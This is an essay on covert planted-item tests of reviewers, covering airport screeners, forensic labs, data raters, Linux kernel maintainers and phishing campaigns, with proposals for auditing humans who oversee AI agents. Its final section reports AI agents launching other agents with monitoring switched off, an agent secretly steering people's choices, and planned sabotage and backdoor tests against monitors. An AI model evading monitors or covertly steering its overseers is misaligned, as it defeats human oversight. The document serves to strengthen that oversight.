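The idea is older than airport X-ray screening. Schwaninger and Wales point to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about inserting artificial signals to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. Airports now do this with threat image projection (TIP), software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require it by regulation, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

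The most detailed public evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, who analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The process had four steps:

1. The software chose 2.9% of bags and added a prerecorded picture of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item to the X-ray image. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about a thousand pictures.
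2. The screener, who knew that some threats were fictional but not which, either let the bag through or pressed a button to report a threat.
3. After pressing the button, the screener learned at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener checked the same bag again without it. If not, staff searched the bag or tested it for explosives.
4. The software recorded a catch or a miss, and these results gave each screener a catch rate.

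European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate is below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores. But some planted threats are much harder to spot than others, so a low score may just be bad luck. Buser and colleagues therefore estimated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance. They consider 0.7 adequate for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for an individual.

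Reliability rises with the number of planted threats per screener. If a test has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

*R* = *k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

This fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 planted threats per screener, and 0.9 required 357. By the last half-year, these numbers had risen to 189 and 728. No screener saw 728 in that half-year, and 82% saw too few to reach even 0.8.

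These numbers are a reason to doubt monthly scores. The average screener saw 345 planted threats in a half-year, or about 58 a month. By the formula, a score based on 58 threats has a reliability of about 0.6 in the first half-year and 0.4 in the last. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks scores every month and sends screeners who score below a secret target to remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. If American screeners see about as many planted threats, luck plays a large part in who is sent to training.

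Reliability fell at the European airport because average catch rates rose to around 90%, which left little room for screeners to differ. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures. At the average rate, a screener would see any one picture only about once every three years, but the same object from any angle more than once a year.

Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average catch rate approaches 90%. This makes it easier to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but it lowers their scores even if they perform as well as before, so scores from different years are no longer comparable. The TSA reviews pictures that screeners often miss, in case they are unrealistically difficult. Some probably are, but an agency that removed pictures just because people missed them would raise its catch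 rate without making anyone safer.

### Do the scores predict how well screeners find real weapons?

The European airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real banned items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items in 1,184 tests. Screeners whose catch rate on planted threats was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item, which corresponds to a catch rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%. The planted-threat scores are therefore informative, but they don't sharply separate good screeners from bad ones. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

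Screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of the real items auditors hid, so a score of 90% on planted threats does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. One likely reason for the gap is that some of the planted pictures look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) found visible artifacts in about one picture in six, but these had only a small effect on detection. The auditors may also have hidden their items unusually well.

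This kind of TIP also cannot measure false alarms, because it includes no clean items. Some airports use another version that can, because it shows complete images of prepared bags, some with weapons and some without.

A permanent programme can also lapse without anyone at headquarters noticing. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of American airports reported no TIP results. The TSA said this was partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, which led staff to switch TIP off for long periods. GAO found that the TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had sent in its results.

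### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Bombs, for example, are harder to find because few passengers carry one. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that were present in either 50% or 1% of images. Searchers missed 7% of the targets in the 50% condition and 30% in the 1% condition, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

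*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In signal detection terms, people's thresholds for reporting a target were about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, but their *d′*, which measures the ability to tell targets from other items, did not change significantly. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true shift could be smaller. It would have to be much smaller to undermine the basic finding that thresholds rise when targets are rare.

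A higher threshold need not be deliberate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) attributes some misses to habit, because people who repeatedly answer "no" start to do so too quickly. Based on an experiment with 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) mainly blames lapses of attention. These explanations matter when choosing a remedy, since telling people to be more suspicious will not help much if they aren't paying attention.

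Detection depends on how rare each type of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Likewise, a reviewer who regularly sees wrong dates in AI-written summaries may stay alert to them but miss a rarer error, such as an invented court case.

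### How planting changes what it measures

Planting flawed items makes flaws more common, so it should raise the catch rate that the tester is trying to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes on a screen. In one experiment with 81 students, mixing 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary trials raised the catch rate on the ordinary targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, while false alarms stayed below 2%.

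The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students who saw planted targets of only one letter became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often and did not examine more shapes in total, which may explain why. If this applies to AI outputs, planting only wrong dates would make reviewers better at finding wrong dates, but their rising score would not be evidence that they had improved at anything else.

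The size of the effect may not carry over to real work. The planted targets raised the share of trials with a target from 20% to 40%, while TIP raises the share of bags with a threat from almost nothing to about 3%. Real weapons also vary far more than two letters do. Still, Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that didn't. Outsiders have trouble checking such findings because American TIP results are classified.

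Other attempts to use planted or more frequent targets have had drawbacks or brought no clear gain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted scans gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

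Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right, but Becker and colleagues recommend telling people about planted targets they miss. The two kinds of feedback probably teach people different things. Screeners who get feedback on every bag are told hundreds of times that it contained no threat, whereas feedback only on planted threats reminds them that there is something to find.

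However, Becker and colleagues' own evidence that feedback helps is weak. Students who received feedback caught 75.1% of targets and the others caught 68.0%, but the gap did not differ significantly between blocks with planted targets and blocks without them, so the students who received feedback may simply have been better at the task. Planted targets also improved detection without feedback, but only when they were of the more frequently planted letter.

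Immediate feedback at airports could also lead screeners to dismiss real threats. If one bag in 1,000 contains a real threat and the software adds fictional ones to 3% of bags, about 97% of the threats that a screener sees are fictional. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who know threats only from TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that nothing was planted. They therefore recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners expect some threats to be real.

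A catch rate measured in a permanent programme applies to reviewers who are used to planted items. If an organisation plants items for a month and then stops, the catch rate from that month may overstate how well reviewers perform during the rest of the year. Keeping the programme running avoids this problem and may prevent some real misses, but then nobody can observe how the same reviewers would perform without it.

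### Blind and declared tests in laboratories

Laboratories have long had to consider whether people work differently when they know they are being tested. In a proficiency test, a laboratory analyses a sample whose correct result the tester knows. If the test is declared, the laboratory knows which sample is the test and can give it to its best analyst or measure it several times. In a blind test, the sample arrives as ordinary work, so the test also covers how staff receive, label and report samples. Blind tests are one of the few ways to detect an analyst who skips the work and invents results, because that analyst can do the work properly when a test is declared.

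In the United States, federal guidelines on workplace drug testing require agencies to send laboratories blind samples equal to at least 3% of the specimens they collect, up to 400 a year. Most of these samples must contain no drugs, so that agencies can detect false alarms as well as misses.

In a study published in 1985, the US Centers for Disease Control had methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. Some laboratories detected cocaine in every sample that contained it, and others detected it in none. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. Methods have changed too much since then for those error rates to describe modern laboratories, but laboratories still have the same reason to take special care when they know they are being tested.

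Most forensic laboratories rely entirely on declared tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on an exception, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which began blind tests of its firearms examiners in December 2015, using mock cases that resembled routine ones. The examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. They never reported a match between items from different guns or ruled out a true match. However, they could also call a comparison inconclusive, so an examiner could avoid both errors by doing so whenever a case was hard.

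A Dutch programme also found no misleading conclusions. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, describes how the Dutch police sent 21 made-up cases to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as real ones in 2015 and 2016. The examiners drew 53 conclusions, so by the rule of thumb for perfect scores, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. It could be higher, because conclusions from the same case are not independent. In three of the 21 tests, examiners could tell that the case was not real, which shows that even a careful test is hard to keep blind.

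These two programmes show that examiners can do well on blind tests, but not whether they would have done better on declared ones. Finding out would require giving examiners comparable samples under both conditions. The closest recent comparison comes from American airports, where TSA staff had been running covert tests at their own checkpoints. In the 2015 fiscal year, the agency hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests.

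TSA officials believed that the local tests had not stayed secret. They had already noticed suspiciously high detection rates at some airports. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted reported trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. Some airports used new recruits or staff borrowed from other agencies as testers. After the TSA discussed the results with the airports, the gap between local and contractor test results narrowed.

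This is good evidence that supposedly blind tests can overstate how well people perform, but it doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The contractor's staff may have hidden items better or marked more strictly. Stricter marking can lower pass rates, as it did on the TSA's annual skills exam in 2010, when the agency's own staff took over the marking from a contractor and were less flexible. The covert-test results are also classified, so the size of the gap is unknown. An organisation that wants to compare blind and declared tests should have the same people prepare and mark both, and assign items to each at random.

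### Hidden questions for people who label data

AI companies usually cannot see how carefully their raters compare answers. One way to check is to hide questions with known answers, often called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) work out how a company could use golden questions to set raters' pay.

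In one of their models, a rater pays attention to a share *e* of the questions and picks an answer at random for the rest. If every attentive rater knows the right answer to a golden question, then

share of golden questions right = *e* + (1 − *e*) / 2

A rater who gets 80% right has therefore paid attention to about 60% of the questions. The 95% interval for that 60% runs from about 25% to 95% with 20 golden questions, and from about 44% to 76% with 100. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

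Liu and colleagues propose a basic wage plus a bonus for raters whose estimated effort is high enough. But with more golden questions, a careful rater is more certain to earn the bonus, and can more safely reduce effort to a level that is only just likely to pass. The company can adjust the pass mark and pay to keep effort where it wants it, but luck then still affects who gets the bonus. They prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4. If effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially.

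Raters can lose access to work as well as a bonus. Liu and colleagues quote someone who had earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for such jobs. This person said other workers tried to cheat and then complained that they "got kicked off and didn't get paid". A rater with unusual but defensible preferences could also be removed and go unpaid if the company chose its golden questions badly.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues want golden questions to have clear answers. If careful people split evenly between two answers, a careful rater will score no better than one who guesses. They also want golden questions to look like the others, so that raters treat them the same way. To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model, an AI model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and select the comparisons with the most certain predictions. In most of the six datasets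 they examined, more than 90% of the most certain tenth of predictions matched the human raters' choices.

This method favours easy questions. A rater who misses several is probably not paying attention, but one who gets them all right may still be poor at spotting subtle errors in fluent answers. The reward model can also be confidently wrong, in which case the company would penalise the raters who noticed the error. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the selection, which would catch some of these mistakes.

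Liu and colleagues tested the method with 90 raters. Some received realistic golden questions chosen by the reward model, and others received questions with an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. In each group, the researchers compared raters who got all the hidden questions right with those who got at least one wrong. The gap in accuracy on ordinary questions was larger with the golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters. The experiment does not show that the golden questions made anyone more careful. Part of the gap may reflect skill or taste, because a rater who agrees with the answer key on one comparison is likely to agree with it on similar ones.

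If workers learn to recognise golden questions, they can answer those carefully and rush through the rest. Their scores then stay high while the quality of their ordinary work falls, and the company keeps paying them bonuses. This is more likely when the company uses few golden questions or keeps the same ones for a long time. To detect it, the company can have experts check a random sample of ordinary answers and compare the results with the golden-question scores.

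### How the programmes differ

The programmes make different compromises between a realistic test and one that is cheap to run.

| | Airport screening | Laboratories | Data labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real bags with added pictures, some visibly artificial | Mock cases or samples that pass through the ordinary process | Ordinary-looking questions with unusually clear answers |
| Feedback | Immediate, for each planted threat | Usually after the laboratory has reported its result | Often only through pay |
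| Frequency | 1–4% of bags | At least 3% under US drug-testing guidelines; often a few cases a month in forensics | From tens to about a hundred questions in the scheme by Liu and colleagues |
| Consequences for staff | Retraining, and sometimes rewards or penalties | Usually a review of the error and corrective action | Loss of a bonus or of access to work |

How often items are planted depends largely on how much work they take to make. Software can add a gun to thousands of images a day, but a convincing firearms case requires somebody to fire guns, package the evidence and write a plausible request. One forensic laboratory's fingerprint section handled 144 blind cases in about two and a half years, or roughly five a month. At that rate, estimating one examiner's error rate with any precision would take many months, so these tests are better suited to judging the laboratory as a whole.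 Programmes that can plant enough items to score individuals tend to use easier or less realistic items.

All of these programmes test attention and skill, and their planted items are seldom designed to match what the reviewer hopes to find. A screener may want to keep the queue moving but has no reason to hope that a particular bag contains a gun. Firearms examiners are more likely to have a preferred answer, for example if they know the police already have a suspect. A laboratory could test for this by sending examiners the same cartridge cases with two versions of the file, only one of which mentions a confession. The published Houston and Dutch results cover whether examiners reached the right conclusion, but not whether they had wanted to reach it.

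In data labelling, the way companies choose golden questions can exclude congenial items. Companies look for questions with certain answers, which tends to leave out disputed subjects, where raters' opinions matter most. Some questions on disputed subjects can still qualify because their flaws are obvious, as with the tiny staff survey about the four-day week. Researchers who have proposed seeding flaws into AI companies' workflows could include such items, but would have to write them deliberately. A reward model trained on the choices of raters who like agreement may be most certain about the agreeable answer. A golden question based on that answer would penalise a rater who saw the flaw.

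## When covert tests cause harm

Airport screeners know that some of the threats they see are fictional, even if they can't tell which, but reviewers in a covert test get no such warning. Several of these tests have ended in apologies, bans or disciplinary proceedings, sometimes even though the reviewers did well.

### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of Linux, a free operating system that runs much of the world's computing infrastructure. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by e-mailing it to the developers. The maintainers, each responsible for part of the code, review the patch and decide whether to accept it.

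In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers four patches under two false names, one of them "James Bond". Each patch supposedly fixed a small bug, but the researchers meant it to contain a flaw. The maintainers didn't know they were part of an experiment, so they reviewed the patches as they would any others and replied. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) traces what happened to each patch.

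| Patch | First reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 7 days | Accepted, and in fact correct |
| 2 | After 7 hours | Rejected as invalid |
| 3 | After 4.5 hours | Judged incorrect; the sender ignored the reviewer's suggestions for fixing it |
| 4 | After 6 days | Judged incorrect; the sender apologised |

The board concluded that the review process had worked as intended. Wu and Lu (2020) give a different account in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They say that as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the bug and supplied a correct version, and that in all three cases the maintainers confirmed they would not use the faulty patch. IEEE S&P, the conference that had accepted the paper, later investigated and reported that developers had rejected the three buggy patches for various reasons, "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves"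 (IEEE S&P, 2021).

The study is therefore a poor measure of the maintainers' catch rate. Even if they recognised all three flaws, catching three out of three is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 63%. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, seems to have credited both the development model and luck. His slides, *Trust and the Linux development model* (Greg KH, 2024), include both "Our development model works!" and "We got lucky".

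The researchers also misunderstood how part of the kernel worked, so at least one patch they meant to be faulty was valid, though their paper still counted it as incorrect. A second flaw is disputed. In a comment under an article by Corbet (2021), *Looking back at the UMN episode*, a developer recalls telling the researchers that a bug they blamed reviewers for missing did not exist, but they were not persuaded.

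The mistake about the first patch also shows how weak their safeguards were. Wu and Lu had planned to stop every faulty patch before it reached the code, but one they had intended to be faulty entered the kernel's repository, and it did no damage because it happened to be correct.

### An ethics review after the experiment

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that review research on people before it starts. Wu and Lu did not consult theirs before sending the patches. They said they had not considered the project human research, because it examined the patching process and collected no personal information. They admitted that the project had wasted maintainers' time, though they had tried to limit this by changing fewer than five lines of code in each patch.

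Academic reviewers scored the paper in the top 5% of submissions to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. One member of the programme committee briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. Wider criticism began in November 2020, after Lu posted the abstract on Twitter. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two co-signatories warned in a letter to the conference, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study could damage trust between academics and open-source developers. They also pointed out that automated systems might copy a vulnerable patch into other versions of the kernel without copying the later fix.

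The conference chairs then asked the researchers to consult their IRB, which ruled that the study was not human-subjects research. The conference kept the paper. When the full committee examined the IRB documents in 2021, it concluded that the researchers had told the IRB too little about the experiment. The committee also objected to the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of accidentally putting bugs into critical software.

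The IRB's ruling depended on what the research was about. Under American federal rules, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with them. The experiment's results were the maintainers' replies to patches. Wu and Lu could argue that they wanted information about a process, but that process consists of people reading patches. The committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects in the strict sense, but it had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected.

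Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim vice-president for research, defended the IRB in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). He thought university departments, rather than IRBs, should oversee computer science experiments, but he agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission. Kroah-Hartman told the magazine he "was not happy to have this pointed out to me after the fact".

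### The ban and the clean-up

In April 2021, the research group sent the kernel developers five more patches. These were honest but poor attempts to fix bugs, and Kroah-Hartman mistook them for another experiment. He asked the other developers to reject everything from the university. The next day, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021) announced in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* that their department had suspended the research.

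The developers then re-examined 435 changes that people linked to the university had made over the years. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Developers had already fixed or removed another 25, and the rest no longer mattered. According to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, Kroah-Hartman thanked over 80 developers for helping with the reviews and fixes. Wu and Lu had worried about wasting a few maintainers' time on a few lines of code, but most of the burden came from this emergency review.

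The review produced a better measurement than the covert test had. About one in seven of the changes that maintainers had approved in the ordinary way turned out to be wrong. This is a direct estimate, based on natural errors, of the share of approved items that are bad. It covers only one university's patches, most of them to obscure parts of the kernel, so it is weak evidence about the kernel as a whole. The researchers could have studied maintainers' past decisions this way without deceiving anyone or sending any flawed patches.

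Honest contributors from the university also came under suspicion. One public notice described patches from its e-mail addresses as submitted in "bad faith", although almost all the faulty ones were ordinary mistakes. When another developer asked whether the community owed the university an apology, Kees Cook, a member of the advisory board, called the wording "sub-optimal" and said it should have distinguished deliberate flaws from unintentional ones.

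The damage to trust went beyond one university. The maintainer who reviewed the third patch took the sender for a beginner and spent time explaining how to correct it, a waste the advisory board found especially hurtful. Reviewers now had to wonder whether a patch from an unknown newcomer was deliberately bad, which gave them a reason to be less generous to real beginners. They had already ignored one honest fix because a researcher had accidentally sent it under the James Bond name.

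### Withdrawal and slow repair

The researchers apologised on 24 April in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), explaining that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the patches. Two days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others treat it as a model. The conference's chairs had been planning a vote on whether to retract it.

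Corbet reports that by September Kroah-Hartman described the community as "pretty much over it" and apologised for yelling at the researchers. He had also put the university in touch with a developer who would guide its return. But according to Kroah-Hartman's slides, a professor asked in November whether the university could start sending patches again, and the developers refused. Patches began to arrive in December anyway, and in January developers noticed that they were incorrect. In February 2022, the university admitted that it had never held the training it had promised.

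The Linux kernel community has since added *Researcher Guidelines* to its documentation. They allow anyone to study public code and e-mails, but require researchers to get explicit agreement from each developer they experiment on, after full disclosure. Under the guidelines, developers who accept patches have consented to receive good-faith contributions, but not intentionally flawed ones.

### Proceedings against Boghossian and Epstein

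Peter Boghossian, who wrote the "grievance studies" papers with two others, faced proceedings of this kind at Portland State University, where he taught philosophy. In December 2018, the university told him that he had broken its rules by studying human subjects (the journals' editors and reviewers) without IRB approval. It barred him from such research until he completed training. It also considered whether the papers' invented data amounted to research misconduct.

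The three hoaxers had defended their project as a "white hat" test of the journals' security. Boghossian saw the proceedings as an attempt to get rid of him. When he resigned in 2021, he ridiculed the idea that the editors were human subjects. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote to the university in support of Boghossian, considered the papers satire and thought it absurd to treat them as false data.

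The satire defence is reasonable for a single parody, but it is harder to reconcile with the project's claims, because the hoaxers counted acceptances, collected reviewers' reports and drew conclusions about whole academic fields. If that was research, the rules for research applied, but they affected the three hoaxers very unequally. James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose had no university posts, so no IRB had authority over them, although they had deceived the same people in the same way as the third hoaxer.

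Some of their papers were also published, so until the hoax came out, a reader could have cited the invented dog-park observations in good faith. John Bohannon took more care with his lichen paper. When a journal accepted it, he wrote that he had found a serious flaw and withdrew it before publication. This protected readers, but reviewers had still spent time on the paper.

William Epstein sent an invented social-work study to several journals, including *Social Service Review*. John Schuerman of that journal complained to the National Association of Social Workers that Epstein had deceived editors without their consent. Epstein argued that the deception was necessary because editors who knew about the test would have treated the manuscript differently. The association eventually dropped the case, but that did not establish a general right to deceive editors.

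### Fake phishing e-mails at work

Phishing e-mails are meant to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and record who clicks, often showing those who do a page that explains the warning signs they missed. These programmes combine planted items with training, and recent large trials suggest that the training achieves little.

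Ho, Mirian and colleagues (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees assigned to training were only about two percentage points less likely to fall for an e-mail than those who were not. Most people who reached a training page spent a minute or less on it. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2022) ran a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of a company and found that training pages could even make people more likely to click. They suggest that the pages may have given employees a false sense of security.

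The choice of lure mattered much more in the healthcare trial. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. The two e-mails were not matched in other respects, so the gap does not prove that people clicked because they cared about their holidays. The second e-mail may have looked more like ordinary office business. But the gap does show that an employer can greatly raise or lower the failure rate by changing the lure.

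This makes it unfair to discipline people over one or two clicks. An employee with a 10% chance of clicking on any given lure has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of clicking at least once in ten campaigns. A rule that punished a single click would therefore punish most such employees, and the rest would escape mainly by luck. If departments received different lures, the rule would also punish some people for getting a harder test.

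Some phishing tests have provoked protest because they promised something that staff badly wanted. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy e-mailed employees about a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded, then learned that they had failed the test and had to repeat their security training. The company apologised. Earlier that year, the newspaper group Tribune Publishing had apologised for a test that promised bonuses of up to $10,000 to staff who had been through pay cuts and unpaid leave. In 2021, the British rail operator West Midlands Trains promised about 2,500 workers a non-existent payment as thanks for their efforts during the pandemic. Their union called the test "crass and reprehensible" and demanded a real bonus.

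West Midlands Trains replied that it had deliberately used the kind of language real criminals use. This is a serious argument, because criminals do promise money. An employer that leaves out planted items that staff want to believe, such as a fake bonus, will not find out how staff respond to them.

These tests were cruel because the employer could have paid the bonus but chose to fake generosity instead. Staff lost a bonus they had briefly believed was theirs, and had a new reason to distrust real messages from management. A frightening lure can do similar damage. In 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent a fake warning about a case of Ebola on campus, then apologised for causing panic and potentially undermining trust in public health messages.

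A flawed item can match a reader's views without leading them to expect a personal benefit. Someone who favours a four-day week may be mildly embarrassed to have approved a flawed summary supporting it. They would have good reason to be angry if they had instead read in the summary that their own department would start a four-day week next month.

### When deception can be justified

The main argument for deception is that people may perform better when they know about a test, as experience at airports and drug-testing laboratories suggests. If Wu and Lu had told maintainers which week the patches would arrive, the results would have meant little. The public also has an interest in knowing whether reviewers of critical software or medical research do their job, and an organisation with weak review may hesitate to agree to a test.

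Research ethics codes accept this argument under certain conditions. American federal rules allow an IRB to waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform participants afterwards. The American Psychological Association's code allows deception only if the study has significant value and no feasible alternative avoids it. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. René Mayrhofer, who signed the letter to the conference, writes in a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that an independent committee, rather than the researchers, has to judge whether they meet such conditions.

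The Linux study met few of these conditions. Nobody independent had reviewed it beforehand, and the researchers did not ask participants for consent to disclose their e-mails until April 2021, eight months after the experiment. The conference's committee also believed that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have had at least as much scientific value and much less potential for harm. A simulation would have lost some realism, because reviewers would not have had their usual workload, but it could have included dozens of flawed patches instead of three, as well as clean ones.

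Telling people about a test in advance doesn't necessarily ruin it. The surgical journals' reviewers had vague advance notice and still missed most of the planted errors. A similar notice might have worked for Linux. Developers made 79,662 changes to the kernel in 2021, so maintainers who knew only that a few test patches would arrive at some point could hardly have given every patch special attention. But they might have become warier of strangers, and such a notice may not satisfy the kernel project's current demand for full disclosure.

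An employer that tests its own staff is in a different position from an outsider. An LWN reader compared the Linux study to the fake phishing e-mails at their workplace, which employees do not individually agree to either. Another replied that somebody senior will have authorised those e-mails, and that staff have probably accepted terms of use that cover them. The employer also pays for the time staff spend on the test and can remove a planted item before it does damage. Wu and Lu had no authority over the maintainers' time or the kernel's code.

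A workplace test can be authorised and still be unacceptable, as when GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing test in 2020 that promised a fake holiday bonus. Employees can seldom refuse a test that their contract allows without risking their jobs, so their consent counts for less than a volunteer's. Before the tests begin, an employer can at least tell them that planted items will appear, who will see the results and whether a failure can affect their pay.

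## Building a planted-item audit of AI overseers

An employer that has warned its staff about planted items still has to decide what to plant, whom to test and how to interpret the results. No AI company seems to have published such an audit of the people who oversee its AI agents, though researchers have proposed several tests that could be part of one. European law will soon require effective human oversight of some AI systems, but it does not specify how a company should prove that its overseers catch errors.

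### Proposals for testing reviewers

The most direct proposal comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want the leading AI companies to plant flaws in the work of the agents they use for their own research and to report the share that gets past every check. One such flaw might be a code change with a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. The flaw would count as missed if neither the company's monitors (AI systems that watch the agents) nor its human reviewers identified it.

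People review very little of this work. From Anthropic's published figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that its agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Monitors flag about 100,000 of these and people review about 50, or one in one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions went to human review. These rates cover only dedicated safety review, not programmers reading an agent's code before using it. A low rate is not necessarily a failure, because 50 well-chosen transcripts could include the worst cases, but nobody has published evidence that the reviewed transcripts do.

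Pistillo and colleagues focus on people because people are the last defence when a monitor fails. Monitors do not cover every platform and may share blind spots with the agents they watch. OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Apollo has planted failures to test monitors at both companies, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people behind those monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step.

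They cite as precedents the fictional weapons inserted into X-ray images at American airports and the samples with known results that clinical laboratories must analyse alongside patients' samples. The miss rate they propose doesn't measure false alarms, and neither does the usual airport software, which includes no clean items. A company should therefore also have to report how often its monitors and reviewers stop sound work.

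A second proposed test covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model. Some of the agents' proposals would contain deliberate flaws, and the company would report what share of those proposals people override. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting, though that figure alone does not show how many would have chosen it anyway. Flaws that support the conclusion reviewers want may matter most in decisions like these. Staff who have worked on a model for months probably hope to read that it is safe to release, and an override rate for all flawed proposals combined would not show whether they check that conclusion less carefully.

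Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose counting natural errors instead. A company would randomly sample AI-written code and analyses and record how people reviewed each one, what defects anyone found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during the review or later. This avoids the question of whether planted flaws are realistic, but it counts only defects that someone eventually finds. If reviewers catch 30 defects and users find another ten, the measured catch rate is 75%. If 20 more remain undiscovered, the true rate is 50%. Companies may also review their riskiest outputs most closely, so closely reviewed work could have more defects than lightly reviewed work even if the review helps.

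Chan and colleagues also suggest that a company instruct an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its working environment, then measure how often the company's oversight catches the attempts. This experiment would provide a known answer, which the defect record lacks. However, the isolated setting is less realistic, and the result would cover the whole oversight system without showing what people contributed.

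Walter made a more demanding proposal in The Parliament Magazine while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Walter wanted the Act to require randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment of high-risk systems, and to keep a system out of use if people could not prevent its biases. In an earlier experiment, Walter and colleagues had found that people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Failing such a trial would have a consequence, which a published miss rate may not. But a trial before launch cannot detect that the same overseers have become careless a year later, so regular planted items would still be useful.

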